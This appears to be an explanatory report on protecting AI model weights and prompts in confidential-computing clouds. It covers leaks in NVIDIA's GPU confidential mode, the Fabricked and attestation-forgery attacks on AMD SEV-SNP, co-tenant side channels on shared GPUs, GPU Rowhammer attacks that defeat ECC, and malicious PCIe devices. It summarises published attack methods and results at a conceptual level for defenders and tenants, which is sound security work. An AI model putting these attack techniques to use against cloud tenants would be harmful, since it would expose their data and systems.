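When the tenant's software frees a block of GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 a series of commands to overwrite it with zeros. The driver signs each command, and SEC2 verifies the signature before wiping, so the host can't shrink the area to be wiped or change its address. For a large block, the driver divides the job into chunks, and SEC2 signals when each one is finished.

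### What the six data paths still reveal

Gu and colleagues tested whether data stays protected as it crosses between the VM and the GPU. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, although their software allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to follow each transfer, and they used the hypervisor to read the shared memory as a hostile host would. They identified six paths:

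| Path | What it carries | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Queue pointers and message headers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The driver's own reads and writes of protected memory | Timing that depends on size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when the GPU logs a fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Page movements and page-table updates | Queue entries, pointers and completion signals on the SEC2 channel |
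| Memory wiping | Signed commands to erase freed memory | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, programs and their settings | Unknown |

A host can learn some of what the driver is doing without breaking any encryption, because the driver encrypts the body of each command but leaves the header and queue information in plaintext. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit to work out what the driver was sending. They found that the plaintext header gives the number of elements in a message, and that when this number is greater than one, an attacker can infer the type of command with high accuracy. The host could therefore tell, for example, when the driver sets up a new task, but it wouldn't see the weights or the prompts.

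The pointers are more serious because the host can write to them, which lets it reorder, repeat or drop the driver's commands. Gu and colleagues describe this manipulation as possible but don't report carrying it out. They call the loss of integrity partial because the host lacks the session key and so couldn't forge a command or change its contents.

Completion signals are unencrypted for a different reason. SEC2 can decrypt and verify messages but cannot encrypt them, so GPU-CC has keys for traffic from the driver to SEC2 but none for traffic coming back. If the host fakes the signal that a wipe has finished, the leftover data would probably reach another program in the same VM rather than another customer, because the card must go through a full reset and wipe before a different VM can use it. Such a leak would still matter to a company that runs jobs for several of its own clients in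 one VM.

Unified virtual memory (UVM), which moves pages automatically between server memory and GPU memory, is an example of a redesigned path. The driver first uses signed commands on the SEC2 channel to set up 16 pairs of working channels, whose queues sit inside the protected region. It then sends encrypted commands, which the GPU decrypts inside that region before running them. Only the SEC2 channel's queue is in unprotected memory. A host could point that queue at its own commands, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

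The timing leak is less useful to an attacker because it shows only roughly how large a transfer is. Nobody has shown that this reveals anything about a model or a prompt. The fault pointer shows the host that an error occurred but not what the error was, and errors are rare enough that Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.

Gu and colleagues attribute most of these gaps to the age of the software. NVIDIA built GPU-CC on drivers it had written for a trusted host, and each path needs its own repairs. Newer releases include some of them. An earlier driver signed wipe commands with a key that it also used for other traffic, whereas newer versions have two keys reserved for wiping. One is an encryption key that the driver doesn't yet use, and they suggest NVIDIA may intend it to hide the wipe commands later. The remaining gaps may also affect GPUs other than the H100, because driver release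 590 still moves data through staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

### The path nobody outside NVIDIA can check

The CUDA path carries the weights and prompts, as well as the GPU programs, their arguments and launch settings, and the queues that order them. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU writes some of these smaller items directly across PCIe in plaintext.

CUDA's runtime and user-mode driver are closed source, so Gu and colleagues had to observe them as they ran. They wrote a test program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and launched a calculation. They also loaded a modified version of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, to log each call. They found that CUDA collected one set of session keys for SEC2 and another for the copy engines, and then used them with OpenSSL.

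The experiment is good evidence that CUDA encrypts traffic in confidential mode. It doesn't show whether CUDA encrypts all of its traffic or how it protects its queues, so tenants have to rely on NVIDIA's word for both. CUDA's queues could have the same plaintext pointers as the GSP's, or NVIDIA may have rebuilt them as it did for unified virtual memory.

### Why breaking the confidential VM breaks the GPU

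GPU-CC depends on a confidential VM, which holds the model and the prompts before they go to the GPU, the driver that controls the card, and the driver's copy of the session keys. An attacker who can read the VM's memory can take the keys and decrypt the traffic in the staging buffers. An attacker who can also write to that memory can take over the driver and request the weights from the GPU. The GPU could not distinguish these requests from the tenant's own, because they would carry valid authentication.

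In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) broke AMD's SEV-SNP in this way on a recent server processor. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine, and needs no physical access. AMD's threat model treats both as hostile, so SEV-SNP is meant to withstand such an attack.

The attack exploits the connections inside the processor. An AMD server chip combines several smaller chips, and a network called the Infinity Fabric carries data between them, the memory and attached devices. AMD's security coprocessor sets the routes to memory. The UEFI sets the routes to devices and should then tell the coprocessor to lock them, but the coprocessor did not check that they were locked. Schlüter and colleagues also found that the fabric applied the device routes first, even when the coprocessor was trying to reach memory.

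When SEV-SNP starts, the coprocessor writes a table in memory that records who may access each page. Schlüter and colleagues left the routes unlocked and diverted those writes so that they never reached memory. SEV-SNP started without an error, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there. The hypervisor could then overwrite pages that the table should have protected.

One of those pages holds the VM's settings, including a bit that permits debugging. The page is encrypted, so the attacker can't write a chosen value, but replacing the ciphertext with other data has about a 50 percent chance of setting the bit. Over 1,006 runs, the attack needed an average of 1.97 attempts and took 1.59 milliseconds. Debug mode then let the hypervisor read and change all of the VM's memory. Because the switch happened after attestation, the tenant had already received a report showing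 debugging off. In a separate test, Schlüter and colleagues gave an altered VM the measurement of a genuine one, and the false report passed every time.

Both tests targeted the processor, but an attached GPU would not have prevented the access. On the company's server, the same access would expose the weights, the prompts and the GPU's session keys, even if NVIDIA's hardware had no flaws.

### Patches, and how a tenant can check for them

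Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes for four series of EPYC server processors, with release dates between 26 November and 15 December 2025. AMD disclosed the flaw publicly on 14 April 2026. On the same day, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced that Google had already applied the mitigation to its SEV-SNP confidential VMs. Tenants of other providers depend on someone installing a BIOS update. They can check for it by comparing the firmware version in the attestation report with the minimum safe value AMD gives for each series.

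AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads all of a VM's memory, and Google Cloud lists both. AMD's summary mentions only some products based on Zen 5, its latest design at the time and the one Schlüter and colleagues tested. But AMD's table of fixes also includes two older generations, so tenants on older servers may also be affected.

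Intel's TDX has had a comparable flaw, which let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM. Google found it in 2025 while reviewing TDX 1.5 with Intel. When a VM was being moved between servers, the host could change its attributes after TDX had checked them but before TDX used them, according to SecurityWeek. The host could then debug the VM, as in the AMD attack. Intel has patched this flaw and four others from the review, and Google Cloud reported in February 2026 that its servers had the fixes. In August, Google Cloud announced upgrades for another group of TDX flaws, some of which could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory.

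Patches reassure a tenant only if the tenant can verify that the provider has installed them. Shen and Qin showed that on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, a host can forge the attestation reports used as evidence. AMD's chips sign these reports with a key that depends on the firmware version. The chip derives the key by hashing a root secret repeatedly, with more rounds for older versions, so that someone who steals an old key can't calculate a newer one. Working entirely in software, Shen and Qin loaded an outdated version of the coprocessor's firmware, exploited a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021, and extracted the root secret.

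With that secret, the attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, including one that the server has never run. For example, if somebody has extracted a Milan server's secret, a report listing the version that fixes Fabricked does not prove that the server runs it. Shen and Qin disclosed the first stage of their attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. They demonstrated it only on Milan, so a cautious tenant can choose a newer processor generation.

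### Administrators with a login

These attacks all break into the confidential VM from outside, but an administrator may not need to break in if the provider also manages the software inside the VM. Many companies deploy their programs with Kubernetes, a system that starts, updates and monitors software across a group of servers. Cloud providers often run Kubernetes as a service, and its administrators can open a command line inside the machines it manages.

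Schambach and colleagues point out that this works on a confidential VM too. A Kubernetes administrator can enter the VM with a standard command and read its data as root, the account with full privileges. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the processor decrypts data for any software running inside the VM. The GPU would also accept the administrator's commands, because they would pass through the tenant's own driver. Attestation at start-up would correctly show a genuine VM on genuine hardware.

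The proposed EnclaveX system gives secrets only to the program that needs them, rather than to the whole VM. A module in the guest operating system measures the running AI program and sends the signed result to a separate attestation service, which releases the decryption keys if the measurement matches the tenant's policy. The guest's kernel also blocks memory dumps, so an administrator who logs in shouldn't be able to copy the keys or the decrypted weights from the program's memory. In tests on an H200, EnclaveX added no measurable delay beyond that of the confidential VM itself.

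The design still relies on the guest kernel to restrain a user with root privileges inside the same VM, and a kernel flaw could defeat that protection. The company can avoid much of the problem by running Kubernetes itself and denying the provider any account inside the VM. That means more work for the company, and its own administrators then have the access that the provider's administrators lost.

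## Other tenants on shared accelerators

A co-tenant is another customer who rents hardware from the same provider. Co-tenants have no administrative power, so they can't change firmware, read other customers' memory through the hypervisor or choose which VM gets which card. But they can run any program on the hardware they rent and time every step. These abilities sometimes let them learn what a neighbour is doing and, on some cards, corrupt data in memory.

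The danger depends on whether the two customers use the same accelerator one after another, use separate parts of it at the same time, or have separate accelerators in the same server. An attacker must first get onto the same hardware as the victim, and *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) cites earlier research that found practical ways to do this in clouds. The company from the earlier example fills most of two GPUs with its 140 GB model, so it is most at risk from whoever rents those cards next and from other customers on the same server. A company with a small model is more likely to share a card, because a provider loses money on an accelerator that is mostly idle.

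### Data left for the next tenant

A program's data stays in an accelerator's memory after the program ends, until something overwrites it. Caches and registers can also keep old values. If nobody clears this data, the next customer can run a program that reads memory before writing to it and finds whatever the previous customer left.

Some GPUs, including models from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, did not clear their local memory between one user's program and the next. Local memory is a small, fast store inside a GPU's compute units that holds intermediate results. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf used this weakness to listen in on an AI chat. An attacker's program that kept taking turns with the chatbot on the GPU could copy the leftover data and reconstruct the model's answers.

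Wiping the card at the end of a rental would not have stopped this attack, because GPUs can run several programs in alternating short time slices, and two customers' programs may alternate throughout one conversation. The GPU then has to clear every place it holds data each time it switches between customers.

A reset doesn't necessarily clear memory either. Vaswani and colleagues describe two ways for a host to reset Graphcore's IPU, and both leave the contents of its on-chip memory in place, so a separate component has to overwrite them. GPU-CC's resets do include a wipe, and ccAI resets ordinary accelerators between tasks. Complete scrubbing leaves the next tenant nothing to read, but it doesn't protect against another tenant using the card at the same time.

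### What neighbours can learn from timing

When two customers run programs on one accelerator at once, each can slow the other down, and an attacker can learn from the delays. Many published attacks use a cache, which keeps copies of recently used data close to the compute units. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read back. A slow read means the victim's program has pushed the attacker's data out. The attacker never sees the victim's data but learns which part of the cache the victim used, and when.

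The same method works on the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent translations from virtual to physical addresses. Jin, Guo and Zhang adapted the method to virtualised NVIDIA GPUs, where several VMs share a card. From one VM, they located hidden opponents in a game of Counter-Strike 2 running in another, and identified the web pages that users of virtual desktops were visiting. Their result shows that separate VMs do not by themselves stop leaks through a shared GPU, although they didn't target an AI model.

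Attackers can also exploit contention, which occurs when their program and the victim's compete for the same link or hardware unit. An attacker who keeps sending data over PCIe can tell when someone else is sending data too, because the attacker's own transfers slow down. Against AI models, this works mainly during training, or when the weights don't fit in GPU memory and have to be moved in and out. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trained model that does fit uses PCIe too little for the attack to work well.

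### NVIDIA's hardware partitions

NVIDIA's main defence for shared GPUs is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which it introduced with the A100 in 2020. MIG divides a GPU into as many as seven instances. Each has its own compute units, memory channels and part of the L2 cache, which all the compute units would otherwise share. Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed that one instance cannot push another's data out of the L2 cache, so Prime+Probe on that cache no longer works between instances.

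Researchers keep finding parts of the GPU that MIG doesn't divide. Wang and Oswald report that instances shared the last-level TLB. On Ampere GPUs, an attacker could use it to identify the neural network a neighbour was loading, but not after loading finished. NVIDIA says Hopper closed this channel. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) describes other leaks between instances, including one that uses frequency scaling (changes in the GPU's clock speed).

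Gu, Levine and colleagues found a leak on Hopper that reveals more about language models. It involves memory barriers, which are instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. On an H100, a barrier in one instance slightly slows a certain kind of memory read in the others, even though the instances use separate parts of the cache. The GPU also issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and language models launch kernels constantly. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, launched about 19,000 while answering one prompt. An attacker in another instance can track the pattern of these launches by timing their own reads.

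Gu, Levine and colleagues tested what the rhythm reveals by recording 300 three-second traces from each of 20 language models and training a classifier on them. The classifier identified the model with an F1 score of 94 percent (F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications). The rhythm also changes when a model finishes reading the prompt and starts writing its answer one token at a time. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the duration of the writing phase gave the exact number of tokens 97.4 percent of the time. The lengths of the prompt and answer hint at the task, since a request for a summary has a long prompt and a short answer.

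The attacker gets exact lengths only when the model handles one request at a time. If the model handles several together, the attacker sees a set of lengths but can't match them to prompts. Other busy instances add noise. On the A100 and A30, launching a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier, so the attack on language models fails there.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more leaks in NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU on one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data to the GPU's own memory. All MIG instances share a limited pool of counters, so an attacker can detect when a neighbour takes over some of them. The researchers used this to tell ten GPU programs apart with 94 percent accuracy. The second leak comes from the driver, which moves data for every tenant and responds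 more slowly when a neighbour keeps it busy. From these delays, the researchers identified language models with roughly 90 percent accuracy or better and estimated how many tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

The tenants in that experiment ran in containers, which share the host's operating system and driver, because NVIDIA doesn't support VM-based GPU sharing on Arm platforms. Confidential VMs each have their own driver, so the second leak would not directly apply to them. But the counters are in hardware, and confidential mode might not separate them.

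Outsiders haven't been able to test MIG in confidential mode. NVIDIA's product page advertises the combination for Hopper and Blackwell, with up to seven isolated instances. But a reply in *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes it as "not currently supported", and NVIDIA's release notes for its r580 software list only modes that assign whole GPUs. All the MIG attacks described here therefore worked against ordinary partitions. Confidential mode turns off the performance counters a spy might use, but the barrier attack doesn't need them because it uses only a clock.

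### Changing memory with Rowhammer

Unlike side channels, which let a co-tenant observe, Rowhammer lets a program change memory it has no permission to write. Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. A program that opens the same row many thousands of times can flip bits in them before the regular refresh restores the charge. Access checks don't prevent this, because the attacker reads only its own rows.

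Memory makers added a defence called target row refresh, which detects rows that are accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers overwhelm it by also reading many decoy rows. A second defence, error-correcting code (ECC), stores extra bits alongside the data. On the NVIDIA cards in these studies, it can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two.

*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto, was the first to show a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. It produced eight bit flips across four sections of memory on an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 percent to about 1 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, which corrected these isolated errors.

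*GPUBreach* (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which gave an ordinary program access to all of the card's memory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026), the program then used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain root access on the host, even with the IOMMU turned on. The attack assumed that ECC was off. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, perhaps because ECC can slow these cards by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of their memory.

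*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC was not enough to protect GPU memory from Rowhammer attacks. Earlier attacks on GPUs opened each decoy row as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and exploits gaps in the schedule of the memory's built-in defence, so it opens those rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. On the A6000, the number of bit flips per gigabyte rose from 16 to about 114,000, which is dense enough that two or three sometimes land in the same ECC block.

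Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on and attacked four sections of the A6000's memory for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it miscorrected without raising an alarm. A detected error stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. At about one error an hour, with 18 minutes for each repair, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for more than a fifth of the day.

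Both kinds of error also led to root access on the host. The silent triple error allowed this even with the IOMMU on. The detected error allowed it only with the IOMMU off, during the roughly 10 milliseconds that the GPU keeps running after detection. Finding usable errors took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack works on four types of card with ECC on. Lin and colleagues demonstrated it with ECC on only on the A6000. They rented the other three types from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. The attacker was also an ordinary user on a single-tenant machine, so the experiment did not cross from one customer's VM to another's.

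| Memory | Cards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips on all four; ECC tested and defeated on the A6000 only |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | No flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2, HBM2e | A30, A100 | No flips |

The A10, L4, L40, A30 and A100 are data-centre cards, so the results so far give no evidence that Rowhammer works on the accelerators most AI clouds use. They don't prove that those cards are safe either, because Lin and colleagues tried their patterns on only 1 GB of memory on each card where they failed, and the A100's result comes from the weaker GPUHammer. Neither paper reports tests on the H100, H200 or B200. According to *GPUBreach*, an NVIDIA security notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. NVIDIA now supports confidential mode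 on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which uses GDDR7, a type of memory neither group tested.

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, recommends that providers with vulnerable cards turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, and warns that a driver update alone won't fully fix the problem. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against sharing GPUs between tenants at all.

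### Giving each tenant a whole accelerator

Confidential computing products already follow that advice. NVIDIA's supported confidential modes assign whole GPUs to one VM, and ITX gives each task a whole IPU. Another tenant who has no program running on the card cannot time its caches, TLB or barriers, and has no memory rows next to the victim's. The provider also doesn't need to identify every component that two tenants might share, which is where MIG has repeatedly failed.

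Vaswani and colleagues consider giving each tenant a whole accelerator affordable because most AI workloads need at least one, and large ones need thousands for hours at a time. Small models are the exception. At 2 bytes per parameter, GPT-Neo 1.3B uses 2.6 GB, or about 3 percent of an H100's memory, but its owner would have to rent the whole card. Gu, Levine and colleagues agree that assigning whole GPUs limits utilisation, though they don't measure by how much.

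According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a 2026 version of its software, all the GPUs in a server must run in confidential mode. This adds to the cost because a provider can't rent out the spare ones as ordinary cards. A separate rule already requires the example company to take eight GPUs to use two.

Some attacks remain possible even when each GPU is assigned to one tenant at a time. The card later goes to another customer, so the provider has to wipe it first. It may also share links with neighbouring cards. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) used contention on NVLink to tell 18 applications apart inside one VM. They also found the leak between VMs on Google Cloud, where an attack on the 3D graphics program Blender reached an F1 score above 88 percent. Giving one VM every GPU in the server would keep other tenants off those links, but at a much higher price.

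The server's processor is also a risk, because several confidential VMs may run on it and share some of its caches even when each has its own GPU. Ciphertext side channels can also reveal information from encrypted memory.

A co-tenant with a vulnerable card of their own could still use Rowhammer on it. If the provider assigns the card to the attacker's VM, the driver runs inside that VM, where the attacker is probably already root, so the published attack would gain little. If customers' containers share one driver, the attack could give the attacker control of the whole server. A confidential VM on that server should withstand this, because it is designed to protect against a hostile host.

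### Should threat models exclude side channels?

Designers have practical reasons to exclude side channels from their threat models. No chip maker can promise that a computation's data won't affect anything measurable about it. Removing timing differences would require fast operations to wait for slow ones, which would slow down hardware that customers rent for its speed. The leaked information is also minor compared with what encryption protects. An attacker who learns that a company runs a Llama model and that an answer had 60 tokens still doesn't have the weights or the prompt.

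NVIDIA took a similar position when Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported their findings on the GH200. It acknowledged the leaks but did not consider them a security issue, saying that they were coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack works through contention in the driver and doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. The Google Cloud result in *NVBleed* also suggests that tenants can't assume they are separated on NVLink.

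A coarse leak, such as which model is running, matters more to some tenants than to others. A public chatbot may advertise which model it uses, but a law firm might not want a rival to know that it has started running a model for patent work. Gu, Levine and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the model can prepare inputs that exploit its known weaknesses. Some services choose a model for each question, so the choice reveals something about the question.

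Tenants also have few ways to protect themselves. They could issue extra barriers at random to hide the real ones, but this slows down their own program. They could merge many short kernels into a few long ones, but this takes a lot of engineering, especially when the kernels come from closed-source libraries. The chip maker is better placed to fix the problem, but it is under much less pressure to do so when the threat model excludes side channels.

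An exclusion can also become outdated. Wang and Oswald found that attacks on GPUs now leak data at rates comparable to those of early covert channels on ordinary processors. Rowhammer shows how fast an attack can improve, although it is not a side channel. Thirteen months after *GPUHammer*, the same type of card produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips, and the recommended defence no longer worked.

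Excluding leaks between co-tenants from the threat model is easiest to justify when one tenant has the whole accelerator, because most of the known leaks then disappear. It is much harder to justify for partitions, which providers sell as a safe way for strangers to share a chip. According to Gu, Levine and colleagues, NVIDIA's documentation presents cache side channels as mitigated in its confidential computing design, so customers could reasonably expect protection from them. Until NVIDIA supports confidential partitions and outsiders have tested them, a tenant who needs to hide which model it runs, or how heavily, should pay for the whole card.

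## Malicious devices

Renting a whole GPU keeps other tenants off the card, but the card still shares a server with other hardware. The company's confidential VM sends traffic through a network card and reads files from a storage drive, and other accelerators may be connected to the same PCIe switches. A malicious device is any attached hardware, whether real, counterfeit or emulated in software, that an attacker controls. It could be one of these other devices, or it could be the device that the company believes is its GPU.

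*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues) describes a way for Arm's confidential VMs to use accelerators safely. The attacker in its threat model can plug in hostile cards, move genuine ones to other slots, give the VM a compromised device or emulate one in software. For each attack, a tenant needs to know who controls the check that should stop it, because a check controlled by the host gives no protection from the host.

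### A peripheral that reads the VM's memory

An attacker who rewrites the firmware of the server's network card can make the card send DMA requests for any address, including the pages where the VM keeps decrypted weights. The IOMMU should block requests for those pages. Every PCIe request carries a requester ID, a number that identifies the sending device, and the IOMMU uses it to look up which addresses that device may access.

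The hypervisor normally writes those lookup tables, so a hostile one can add the VM's pages to the rogue card's entry. Sridhara and colleagues note that this is true on Arm, Intel and AMD machines. Confidential VMs therefore need another safeguard that the hypervisor cannot change. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) keeps a table that assigns each block of memory to one of four "worlds", including one reserved for confidential VMs. Only the most privileged firmware can change this table, and the hardware checks it even when the IOMMU's tables would allow the request. On AMD's processors, the security coprocessor controls the settings that keep devices out of confidential memory.

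The rogue card can still reach the staging buffers, but it will find only authenticated ciphertext there.

### One card attacking another

The rogue network card could also send its requests to the GPU instead of to server memory. A PCIe switch can pass a request directly between two cards connected to it, which is useful when a network card delivers data to a GPU. The request then never reaches the root complex, so the IOMMU doesn't check it. If the GPU is in normal mode, the rogue card could read the weights through the same memory windows that a hostile host would use.

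A PCIe feature called Access Control Services makes switches send requests between cards up to the root complex for checking. The host's software turns this feature on or off, so it protects the tenant from a rogue card only if the host is honest. Requester IDs don't reliably identify the sender, because the sending card fills in the ID and a malicious card could use another card's.

The accelerator therefore has to protect itself. GPU-CC does this with a firewall inside the GPU, which NVIDIA's signed firmware configures. The firewall should block a neighbouring card's requests for the protected region just as it blocks the host's, since both arrive over PCIe. A malicious card may still be able to use the few registers that the firewall leaves open. An accelerator without a firewall needs external protection, such as the packet filter in ccAI by Wang and colleagues.

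### A device that exists only in software

Hypervisors routinely emulate disks and network cards, and a hostile one could emulate a GPU. The emulator would return the same register values to the driver as an H100 would, receive the tenant's weights and save a copy. It could also run the model on a real GPU elsewhere so that users got normal answers.

Authentication should expose an emulated card. The VM sends a random number, and a genuine card signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The card also supplies certificates that link its key to the maker. An emulator can copy the certificates, which are public, but it can't produce the signature.

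The tenant controls the attestation check because the tenant's software decides which certificates to accept and whether to continue after a failure. The software must also tie the signed report to the keys that encrypt the traffic, since a host could otherwise present a report from another GPU.

### A counterfeit or swapped accelerator

A counterfeit card fails authentication for the same reason as an emulated one. According to Gu and colleagues, the identity key in each NVIDIA GPU is unique, and only the SEC2 security processor can read it. The GPU signs its attestation reports with another key descended from this one. Relabelling a cheaper chip as an H100 would not give it a valid identity key.

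The host could also substitute a genuine card whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked, or one that an attacker has opened and modified. The card's signature would still be real, so the tenant also has to check the card's model and whether NVIDIA has revoked its certificate. A tenant worried about modified cards could accept only individual cards on a list, but it would then need the provider to reserve them.

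Swapping the card after the tenant has checked it should not work, because the replacement doesn't have the session keys. The driver would detect authentication failures and could stop sending data.

### A genuine accelerator with hostile firmware

The attacker can instead keep the real card and replace its firmware, for instance through the baseboard management controller. On NVIDIA's H100, a chain of signature checks should reject the replacement. The host can't turn these checks off because they start from code fixed in the chip. The tenant has to decide which signed versions are acceptable and compare them with the card's measurements, which are signed hashes of the firmware it loaded.

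Measurements usually describe firmware as it was when it loaded, so the card may keep reporting the same hashes after an attacker exploits a bug in the running firmware. A signature check also cannot detect firmware that was malicious when the maker signed it.

Network cards and drives may lack signed firmware, but a confidential VM sends them only ciphertext. The VM needs a better basis for trusting an accelerator, which computes on plaintext.

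### How a confidential VM admits a device

NVIDIA built GPU-CC's checks for its own driver and cards. The PCIe standard now includes a procedure that devices from any maker can follow, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which AMD helped to develop. Once a VM has accepted a device under TDISP, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly, without a staging buffer.

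The procedure depends on a TEE security manager, a trusted component of the server's processor. Xu (2026), in *coco/tdx-host*, a patch for the Linux kernel, describes it as the agent that speaks TDISP to devices and manages private memory. The hypervisor can ask the manager to begin a step but shouldn't be able to forge the result. Admission works like this:

1. The host asks the security manager to connect to the card. The manager opens an SPDM session, checks that the card holds the private key for its certificate, and agrees on session keys. It also sets up encryption of the PCIe link.
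2. The card reports its measurements over the SPDM session.
3. The host assigns the card, or part of it, to the tenant's VM. The security manager tells the card to lock its configuration.
4. The VM obtains the certificates, the measurements and an interface report, which lists the card's memory ranges and security settings.
5. The tenant's software compares this evidence with its policy and accepts or rejects the card.
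6. If the tenant accepts, the security manager starts the card's interface, and the processor allows it to reach private memory.

TDISP keeps track of these steps with four device states:

| State | What it means | Access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can still change the configuration | No |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The configuration is fixed while the tenant inspects it | No |
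| RUN | The tenant has accepted the device | Yes |
| ERROR | Something has violated the locked configuration | No |

The device is locked before the tenant inspects it so that the host can't show the tenant a safe configuration and then change it. The flaw that Google found in Intel's TDX in 2025 came from a similar gap between checking something and using it. If the host changes a protected setting on a locked device, the device enters the ERROR state and the tenant has to start again.

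The standard leaves some choices to processor makers. The slides for *SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024), a talk on AMD's version, have question marks beside the options for which side should start the lock and run steps. They also include a step in which the VM validates the device, so the host cannot complete admission alone.

A processor must also keep a card that one tenant has accepted out of other tenants' memory. Arm's table does not ensure this, because it separates confidential VMs from ordinary software but puts all the confidential VMs in one world. ACAI prevents such access by giving each card exactly one owner and keeping the card's address translations the same as the owner's.

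Direct access reduces the work needed for each transfer. Sridhara and colleagues count three copies and two software encryption or decryption operations when data goes through a staging buffer, compared with one copy and no such operations in ACAI. ACAI's overhead still averaged 43.5 percent on a GPU and 12.1 percent on an FPGA compared with no protection, though these are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board.

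Direct access also increases the harm that a malicious card can do if the VM wrongly trusts it. With a staging buffer, the card can read only the data that the driver sends it. Once the VM admits the card under TDISP, it may be able to read other parts of the VM's memory, such as those holding the keys to the company's storage, unless the VM restricts it further.

### Intel TDX Connect and AMD SEV-TIO

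Intel's implementation of this procedure is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO). They offer the tenant much the same thing and differ mainly in where the security manager runs. Gao (2026), in *Introduce a "tdx_host" device*, explains that Intel has no separate hardware for this manager and uses a firmware module on the main processor. AMD uses its security coprocessor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), according to *Enabling core infrastructure on AMD SEV TIO*.

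| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| Security manager | The TDX module, on the main processor | The PSP, a coprocessor on the same chip |
| Link encryption in Linux | Patches under review in 2026 | In version 6.19 |
| Device acceptance in Linux | Follows link encryption | Patches under review since February 2026 |

In 2025, AnandP reported in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that many Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, but did not expect host operating systems and devices to support it until later that year. Microsoft committed to using TDX Connect in future Azure machines, and NVIDIA planned to support the device side on Blackwell.

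Linux, which many cloud servers run, took longer than that. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added link encryption for SEV-TIO but only a skeleton of the functions that TDISP needs. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four phases in the shared plan for Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V machines: link encryption, locking and acceptance, secure memory access, and device attestation. The patches it describes, from February 2026, covered the second phase for AMD. Certificates and measurements come in the last phase, so a system that has completed only the early phases may encrypt the link without giving the tenant a standard way to check what is at the other end.

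Intel's Linux support was further behind. Xu posted 31 patches for TDX Connect's link encryption in March 2026 and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". One supporting piece, a virtual device through which Linux manages Intel's TDX firmware, entered a development branch in May.

By spring 2026, both technologies were available in hardware, but support in mainstream Linux was unfinished. Later phases were still to come, so it probably remained unfinished late in the year. The Linux patches don't show whether any public cloud already lets tenants admit a GPU this way, because providers can run their own software ahead of Linux and Azure uses Microsoft's hypervisor. Gu and colleagues found trusted I/O disabled or unavailable on their H100 server, and NVIDIA's driver release 590 still uses staging buffers on Blackwell.

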